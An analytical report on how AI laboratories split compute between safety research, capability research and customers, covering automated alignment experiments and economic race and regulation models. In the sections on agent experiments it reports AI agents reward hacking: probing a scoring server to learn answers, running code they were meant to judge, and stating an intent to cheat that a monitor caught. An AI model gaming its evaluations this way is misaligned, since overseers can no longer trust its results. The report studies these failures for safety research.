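Google continued to release models, including four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a repost and a weak source for the exact count. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of AI improving itself. Releases are a poor measure of how Google divides its chips, because it could have trained these models months earlier and increased its safety compute since. They do show that a delay at Anthropic did not stop its competitors from shipping products.

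A PYMNTS headline contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta moving ahead at full speed. Meta has been expanding its compute, but its total growth doesn't show how much of the new capacity goes to safety, and no public figure for Meta is comparable to Chen's. If a company doubles its compute and keeps the same safety share, its safety compute also doubles, but its compute for capability research grows by a far larger amount.

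### What outsiders can check

No outside body is known to have confirmed how much compute either company moved. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a laboratory can let outsiders see internal data, but its reported findings concern the speed of development. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a company with access like an employee's. The voluntary White House Accord calls for similar steps across the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that the laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The division of compute is probably one of those secrets, since it reveals which research a company considers promising.

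Staff at both companies also have doubts. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions told Axios that models were improving faster than the tools for controlling them, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the report. Some wanted to pause the training of more powerful systems. Their accounts suggest that the extra resources had not resolved these concerns inside the companies. However, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and outsiders cannot examine the unreleased models in question.

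OpenAI may already have some of the records that a check would need. Inc. Russia describes a system called Control Room, with which OpenAI tracks the computing jobs its models run internally and can stop any that look dangerous. An evaluator with access to those records could add up the chip-hours spent on safety before and after August, if OpenAI had labelled the jobs by purpose.

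## What safety researchers can do with more compute

More compute helps a safety team only if a lack of compute is limiting its work. A team can also lack people to run experiments, ideas worth testing, or access to the models it wants to study. Researchers disagree about which of these shortages matters most. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents did most of the research, which suggests that compute can now partly make up for a shortage of people.

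### Whether compute or people is the limit

Jan Leike has reported shortages of both compute and researchers. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), which Leike co-authored after moving to Anthropic, says that progress in alignment was "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Both statements can be true, since the OpenAI team reportedly had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, mostly on old chips, while Anthropic's safety researchers may have tens of thousands of chips. The 2026 paper's authors also had a reason to stress the shortage of people, because they were presenting a way to replace them.

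According to notes by David Demitri Africa, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also sees a shortage of labour as a key bottleneck, specifically of "smart executors" who can carry out a research plan well. The same notes describe a Google DeepMind project on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge find the right answer. The difficulty of the problem seems to have held the project back. It had very strong teams and access to automation, but went slowly because problems that were hard to foresee kept appearing. For example, members of the AI juries tended to agree with one another too much.

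The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, writes in *How to pace the US frontier* that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, either for experiments in advance or for checks while a model runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes large-scale progress in AI research in general to "tools and resources", which determine how many experiments researchers can run at once and how soon they get results.

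How much compute a safety team can use depends partly on the size of its experiments. Suppose a team has ten researchers, each of whom can supervise three experiments at a time. If each experiment needs 8 chips, the team can use at most 240. If each needs 1,000, the team could use 30,000 and will probably never have that many. Access to a lab's models and training systems can matter more than the number of chips. Both of the 2026 experiments relied mainly on freely available models, but each also included a trial on a Claude model. Those trials needed Anthropic's own models and training systems, so an outside team could not have run them with any number of chips.

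### How much compute different work needs

The table gives rough calculations for a model with 100 billion parameters, which show how widely the needs vary. Training the model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about two. The calculations use an assumed H100 speed of 400 trillion operations a second in training or when reading text in bulk, and 100 trillion when the model works as an agent. They also use the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour.

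| Work on a 100-billion-parameter model | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record its internal activity over 1 billion tokens and analyse one layer | 220 | $440 |
| The same for all 100 layers | 8,500 | $17,000 |
| Plant a fault by further training on 100 million tokens | 42 | $83 |
| Make 50 such models | 2,100 | $4,200 |
| Train the model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, with the fault planted early | 4.2 million | $8.3 million |
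| Run 3,000 long agent tests of 10 million tokens each | 17,000 | $33,000 |
| Run 300,000 of them | 1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Prove a theorem about how a trained system behaves | almost none | almost nothing |

Much of the compute in interpretability goes to the second model, which sorts the recordings into recognisable concepts. The figures in the table are for a second model with 20 billion parameters for each layer. A team can learn something from a single layer with a few chips, but a tool that covers every layer needs nearly 40 times as much compute.

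Planting a fault in a finished model takes little compute, but the result may differ from a fault that develops during ordinary training. To study a fault that develops in training, the team may have to repeat the training, which in this example takes 100,000 times as much compute. Most teams have far too little compute to do this for the largest models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If that took 60 days, repeating it once would take nearly four months on 52,000 similar chips, the rough estimate for all of Anthropic's safety research.

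The compute needed to test for a failure depends on how rare the failure is. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, a team needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A team therefore needs about 3,000 tests for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tests, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Short tests use much less compute than long ones, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for hours or days.

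Theorists mainly need time and colleagues, and perhaps a few chips to check an example. A fixed share of a laboratory's compute would do little for a theory group unless the group could exchange it for salaries or use it to run AI models as assistants.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model (the teacher) had 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model (the student) had 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents had to find a way to train the student well using the teacher's labels, which were often wrong, without seeing the correct labels.

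The measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the best possible score is 80 percent. If the student trained by the teacher gets 65 percent, the method has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible one.

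Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned their score. After five days and about 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97 percent. The experiment cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

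Their methods ranged from simple ones to ones that combined many steps. One of the simple methods kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the stronger model already grouped similar texts, and it recovered 75 percent.

The comparison favors the agents, because they worked for much longer and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week work 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, their time would cost $16,800. The agents therefore cost about the same as the people and achieved far more.

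People still picked the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a different direction. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the people had, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

### Why the result may not carry over

Anthropic chose the problem because success could be measured by a single number. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. They also cheated. One changed its answer to a single question and learned the correct answer from whether the score rose. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

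When transferred to other tasks, the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78 percent on the small models, so they may never have tried the best method on Sonnet 4. They think their technique for drawing out the model's preferences was too simple. A single failed trial doesn't rule out that the agents' work can transfer to production models, but nobody has shown that this work did.

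### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train faults out of models. Zhang and colleagues had built a simpler agent for this purpose in March, described in *A3*. The August experiment covered ten faults:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
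- jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination (making claims that a source does not support)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a second AI system read their code to enforce this.

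Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the check for lost abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points, and the models scored lower on following detailed instructions in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error.

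For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas 20 percent. But the human figure is an average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method scored only 20 percent better than the best of them.

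Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck, while each person had one attempt. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have done better. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. In April, separate starting directions had helped a great deal, so it is still unclear how much human guidance adds.

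The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that are already well understood, which fits the evidence better.

### What the August experiment cost

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. If each of 150 attempts used a chip for an hour, including training and testing, that would add about $300 at $2 per chip-hour. Searching for a way to fix one fault would then cost around $1,300, about as much as paying one person for eight hours.

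Chips for experiments rose from about a quarter of the total cost to four fifths when Chen and colleagues moved to larger models. In two further runs, they had 12 agents try to fix ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight H100s for seven days, so each run used about 16,000 H100-hours, worth $32,000. The agents themselves would have cost about $8,000 per run, at the same rate of $4 per agent-hour.

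More compute did not always bring more progress. In the run on the larger model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and their next 112 attempts failed to beat it. Nearly half the chip time produced no improvement. Some attempts produced models with higher safety scores, but those models refused too many harmless requests and failed the checks.

The benchmarks can also stop being useful while agents are still improving on them. In a separate audit of deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The extra attempts it took to get from the middle of the ranking to the top produced no measurable reduction in deception. Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to be sure that this holds generally.

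The researchers also tested a case closer to a laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet was trying to raise its score on the same type of audit used to measure the result, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit didn't cover. But it suggests that a model can help align a somewhat stronger one when people can measure the fault.

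### Compute as research labour

If agents can do much of the research, safety teams can use extra compute without waiting for more people to run experiments. A team that could supervise only 30 experiments might supervise hundreds. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours.

If each agent used eight chips, as in the larger August runs, 52,000 H100-equivalents would support 6,500 agents working day and night, not counting the chips needed to run the agents themselves. The share of a laboratory's compute that goes to safety would then determine much of the safety research workforce as well as the size of its experiments. A team with too few chips could not make up the shortfall by hiring a few more people.

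Adding agents does not shorten every project. If each experiment takes two hours and depends on the result of the one before, ten experiments take 20 hours however many agents there are. Agents working in parallel may also repeat one another's ideas. Harder faults will need more compute for each attempt. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only in tasks that take agents days, which would rule out trying hundreds of methods for half an hour each.

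### Checking the results

People also have to decide which results to believe. The 12 agents working on the 32-billion-parameter model submitted 341 trained versions in a week, about 28 each. At that rate, 6,500 agents would submit roughly 185,000 a week. Spending an hour reviewing each one would take more than 4,600 full-time staff.

A laboratory could check only the best results and leave the rest to automated monitors. In the August experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 was a method the researchers reported. The agents often wrote that they intended to cheat, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model that pursued high scores more strongly might hide that intention.

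If human checking takes a fifth of a project's time, agents that do everything else instantly can make the project at most five times faster. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint on software development as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research may be easier to check for now. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them.

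Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research involves judgements that no benchmark can settle, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. They argue that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. The laboratory would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model.

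A summary from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives several reasons this may be worse when AI agents do the research than when people do. Training that rewards convincing work tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. The agents' mistakes may not look like human mistakes, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, so agreement among a hundred of them could be little more reliable than the opinion of one.

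With more compute, safety researchers can run more tests of their methods on unfamiliar tasks. One agent team developed a method on a single prompt-injection benchmark, where it closed 71 percent of the gap. The method closed almost none of the gap on a second benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a third. Without those other two benchmarks, it would have looked like a success. But someone must first know what to test, and Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck as agents produce more ideas. It hopes that better methods for weak supervisors will eventually help train agents to judge vaguer questions.

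### The same gain for capability research

Agents also speed up capability research, which may suit them better than safety research does. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Speed is easy to measure, as were the goals in both safety experiments.

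Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research is fairly easy to verify and that companies are trying hard to make their models good at it. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering. Its author spent about a week on the question and warns that the estimate is very uncertain.

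If that forecast is right, safety research would account for a shrinking share of progress even if its share of compute stayed constant. Suppose a laboratory uses 5,000 chips for safety research and 35,000 for capability research, a ratio of one to seven. If agents double what safety researchers get from each chip but multiply what capability researchers get by ten, the effective ratio falls to one to 35. To restore the original ratio, the laboratory would have to increase its safety chips from 5,000 to 25,000, even if it added none for capability research.

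Compute for safety research may not need to grow in proportion to compute for capability research, since a method that works on one model can sometimes be used on the next. Safety researchers can also use the better agents that capability research produces. How much this helps depends partly on when they get the agents, which is why the forecast recommends giving them special access. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this to a limited extent.

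## Economic models of dividing compute between safety, capability and customers

Economists have used two kinds of model to study how laboratories divide compute between safety and other uses. In race models, several developers each decide how careful to be, and competition pushes them towards less safety than they would choose together. Gan models a single laboratory under a regulator to work out how much compute should go to safety, when, and where that compute should come from. Both kinds of model start from an assumed level of danger rather than a measured one.

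### Why racing developers neglect safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team wants to finish first and will skimp on precautions if that helps. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

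In a simplified race between two teams, each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the higher score wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in skill and chooses caution *s*. The follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the follower holds back only if *s* is at most 0.2/*e*. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can choose a caution of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the probability of disaster at that level is 80 percent. If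 a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own (*e* = 0.5), the limit rises to 0.4, and the probability falls to 60 percent.

Adding teams to the race shrinks the leader's average lead, which leaves less room for caution. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five leads by a sixth.

*Racing to the precipice* also contains the surprising result that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows its lead is small has a stronger motive to cut corners. Later work casts doubt on whether the result holds generally. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a model in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

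### What cheaper compute does to safety

In their own model, Jensen and colleagues have developers buy compute at a market price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's results follow two equations:

performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of no disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster causes losses for every developer. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

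If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, and less likely when it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute for either purpose doubles its direct effect. Suppose also that a developer whose odds of safety are 4 to 1 quadruples both kinds of compute when the price falls. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 5.7 to 1, and the probability of safety rises from 80 to 85 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 2.8 to 1, and the probability falls to 74 percent, even though the developer uses four times as much compute for safety and keeps safety's share constant.

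Developers can also change the split. When θ is large, a higher price makes them cut performance more than safety, and a lower price has the opposite effect. The 2026 rise in chip prices could therefore have made AI development safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite many studies of how performance improves with compute, but far fewer of how safety does.

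They also consider a discount for one developer, such as cloud companies give to AI laboratories they work with. A discount large enough to put rivals practically out of the race makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win and still spend a lot on safety. But this result assumes the prize is fixed. If a more capable AI is worth more even without competition, the winner has a reason to keep spending on performance. A smaller discount can increase the danger by intensifying the race.

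Supporting the more careful developer does not always help either. It is usually the better choice when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, supporting it can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they tested these claims numerically with many combinations of parameter values. They call the results robust observations about the model and do not claim to have proved them.

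### Why firms race when they expect to lose by it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

In the model, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the school where two of the model's authors work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

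For example, suppose six equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, and the winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. The expected value of AGI to the winner is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If one firm leaves and the risk stays the same, its expected loss is 20. If it stays, it also has a one-in-six chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to about 18.7. Every firm therefore stays, although all six would be better off if nobody raced.

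The critical number also determines how extra resources, including compute, affect safety. AGI always arrives sooner when each firm has more resources. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, but above that number they make it more dangerous. This condition differs from the one in Jensen and colleagues, which depends on how hard capable systems are to make safe. A government would therefore need to understand both the technology and the market to predict whether cheaper compute would improve safety.

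A firm can improve the outcome by credibly committing to more safety, because its competitors should then slow down too. Google kept releasing models in 2026 after the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, but this is a weak test of the prediction because an endorsement is much weaker than a commitment that rivals can check. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support regulation for the same reason, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

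*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines how much society should spend, whereas race models explain what developers would do. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, if the spending works. In most cases that Jones considers, at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations. The economic argument for regulation is that a racing firm would spend less than society should.

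### Gan's model of a regulated laboratory

Gan follows a laboratory from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory divides its compute so that

research share + safety share + customer share = 1

Research here means capability research. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share is a growing number of chips.

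Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the research share cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it was. Over the period, research also becomes ten times faster for the same compute, because the models help to build their successors. A laboratory that halved its research share throughout would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because a laboratory that falls behind has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

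Safety research builds up knowledge that protects against later dangers. Gan's formula for the speed of learning, compared with its speed at a 5 percent safety share, is

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At the usual share of compute for safety, half of what the laboratory learns comes from studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. At a 5 percent share, this learning halves the danger about every eight months.

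The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk comes from having a capable model in use, and this part grows with every month spent at that level of capability. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Slower progress adds to the risk from use but gives safety researchers more time to learn before each step.

Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe by adding up the monthly hazards, where each hazard is the chance of catastrophe in that month if none has happened yet. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^−*H*, where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, in Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The assumed full-speed probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

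The regulator tries to minimize the total hazard under two limits: customers may lose only a certain amount of service, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The time limit represents the threat of a rival overtaking the laboratory. The value customers get rises with the square root of their compute, so each further chip taken from them reduces that value by more than the last.

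### The example

At full speed, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth (a factor of ½ + ½√2, or 1.21).

In the main example, the regulator may reduce the value customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5 percent. Because value grows with the square root of compute, the regulator can take 22 percent of customers' compute within that limit, which lowers their share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Safety's share rises to 14.8 percent. Learning becomes 36 percent faster, so the danger halves about every six months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, without delaying capability research.

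Customers lose about two months' worth of average service. Over five years, that is a loss of less than 0.4 percent, because the compute available to them keeps growing. But a 57.7 percent chance of losing control of AI would still be intolerable. The example shows that additional safety compute can be worthwhile, but that tripling it may leave most of the danger in place.

### The case for spending safety compute early

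The regulator can reduce the risk further by moving safety compute towards the start, without asking customers to give up more compute. Gan compares plans in which capability research keeps its 50 percent share throughout. The approximate months in the table come from applying Gan's formulas to the capability levels at which the shares change.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Loss to customers | Probability of catastrophe |
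|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | none | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 11.5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 11.5% | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing safety's share once, so a regulator would not need a complicated schedule. In the two-stage plan, safety has its larger share early, for about two thirds of the period, while the laboratory makes less than a third of its progress. The second half of the progress, which carries three quarters of the danger at full speed, takes only the last three months.

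Spending compute on safety early is useful because the knowledge gained protects everything that comes later. Customers also lose less at that stage, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. The two-stage plan takes nearly half of the customers' compute for a year, but that year accounts for less than half of the service's total value.

Gan's companion paper models the extreme case, in which a laboratory first puts all its compute into safety and then resumes development. After a year its compute has quadrupled, so it can match its original research speed with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50, and use many of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even at the lowest safety productivity for which the plan works. But customers lose as much value as they would have received in the first two years, or 13 percent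 of their value over five years. A real company would struggle to survive this without outside money.

Delaying safety research could be better if it became much more productive as models improved. The Superalignment team's plan relied on such a rise in productivity. In Gan's model, the best plan can shift compute from customers to safety over time only if safety productivity more than triples during the period, and even that might not be enough. The experiments with AI research agents make a large rise plausible, but they also give a reason to start early, because people need time to learn how to check the agents' work.

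If OpenAI had waited until the fourth year to provide most of the compute it promised in 2023, safety researchers would have had few chips during the period when, in this model, extra compute helps most.

### Who should give up the compute

The regulator can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. If it takes one percentage point from research, the laboratory finishes about three days later. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so in the main example, taking a point from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking a point from customers.

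But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it is finished. Gan considers two extreme cases. If customers can use all the released compute, their share jumps to 95 percent when the research ends, and the regulator gains more safety per unit of service lost by taking compute directly from customers. If they can use none of it, their share is 45 percent after the research ends, and the regulator gains more by taking compute from research.

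If customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute after completion, the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they would receive less, some should come from capability research too. This threshold comes from comparing the value customers get just before and just after completion. If their share rises from 35.2 percent to 95 percent, that value rises by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent. If their share rises only to 63.5 percent, the value rises by 34 percent, and taking compute from customers then loses as much value as taking it from capability research.

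The rule also depends on how much the regulator is willing to take. As customers lose more compute, each additional chip becomes more valuable to them. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent of their service during the period, taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss, even if customers could use all the compute that research releases. If the limit is 69 percent, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, while a plan that also slows research reduces it to 21 percent.

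If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, a percentage point should come from research even under the smaller limit, because it is then a smaller part of research's share and removing it causes less delay. If research starts with less than 42 percent, removing a point causes more delay, so the point should come from customers' share even if customers can use none of the released compute.

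According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its capability research should pay. But subtracting free users and safety research could leave only 62 percent, even before subtracting the staff's everyday use of Claude. Because the 73 percent is a minimum, the true share could be above or below the 64 percent threshold, and Gan accepts that it might be below. The estimated fall in OpenAI's research share between 2024 and 2025 was enough to move it from above the threshold to below it.

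### Which conclusions survive changed assumptions

Gan reruns the 11.5 percent example with different assumptions. The last two columns of the table show which source of safety compute is cheaper. A threshold above 100 percent means that safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers can use.

| Assumption | Threshold | If customers can use all the released compute | If they can use none |
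|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 63.5% | customers | research |
| Probability of catastrophe is 25%, not 75% | 63.5% | customers | research |
| Development takes 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% | customers | research |
| Danger from use continues undiminished after completion | 65.8% | customers | research |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | research | research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | customers | customers |
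| Research speed responds weakly to compute (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% | research | research |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% | customers | customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% | research | research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | customers | customers |
| Value to customers levels off faster (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% | research | research |
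| Value to customers levels off more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | customers | customers |

The best division of compute depends heavily on ordinary economic and technical quantities, such as how much an extra chip speeds up research and how much customers value additional use. It depends very little on the probability of catastrophe, which helps because people disagree widely about that probability.

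The calculation's assumption about customer demand is particularly weak. The square root in the main example implies that a 10 percent price cut would raise use by about 20 percent, but short-run estimates that Gan cites suggest a rise of only slightly more than 10 percent. If so, the value of additional use levels off very quickly, and safety compute should come from capability research in every case. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, as they find new uses for cheap AI. Until long-run estimates exist, the evidence favours taking safety compute from capability research more than the main example suggests.

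The advantage of using safety compute early is more robust. Gan tested different assumptions about the danger and found that moving safety compute earlier lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, with the smallest gains where the risk was already low. The argument is weaker, but still holds, if the danger continues after completion. It also depends on counting a lost unit of service equally at every date. If customers cared less about additional service as AI made them richer, the regulator would have more reason to use safety compute later.

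Gan also tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. A regulator must set constant shares before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the regulator's rule comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant rule for that version. A regulator could therefore choose a sensible share without knowing how productive safety research is.

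How much this share reduces the probability of catastrophe is far less certain. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the probability at full speed is 97.9 percent, and raising safety's share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. If safety research is one and a half times as productive, the same share lowers the probability from 51 to 31 percent.

### How far the model applies to real laboratories

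The main risk figures are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. One is the 75 percent probability, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. Another is the project's estimate that the risk would be 40 percent if companies had to show that their systems were safe. Gan interprets this as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and bases the assumed productivity of safety research on it. That interpretation makes safety research quite productive. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best twelve-stage plan without research cuts would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 51 percent.

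Gan presents the results as conditional, not as forecasts. The computer search may not have found the best plan in every case. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, then checked the output and took responsibility for it.

The model includes only one laboratory and represents its rival as a deadline. In a race, competitors would respond. They might slow down if they believed the laboratory's commitment, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, or use the delay to catch up and then cut their own safety work. The deadline does not affect the main examples, because no plan in them takes more than 5.5 of the 12 months. If a rival were only three months behind, some of the plans that slow research would miss the deadline. The case for taking compute from customers is stronger when rivals are close, because doing so does not delay new capabilities. However, customers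 could switch to a competitor, a possibility Gan leaves out.

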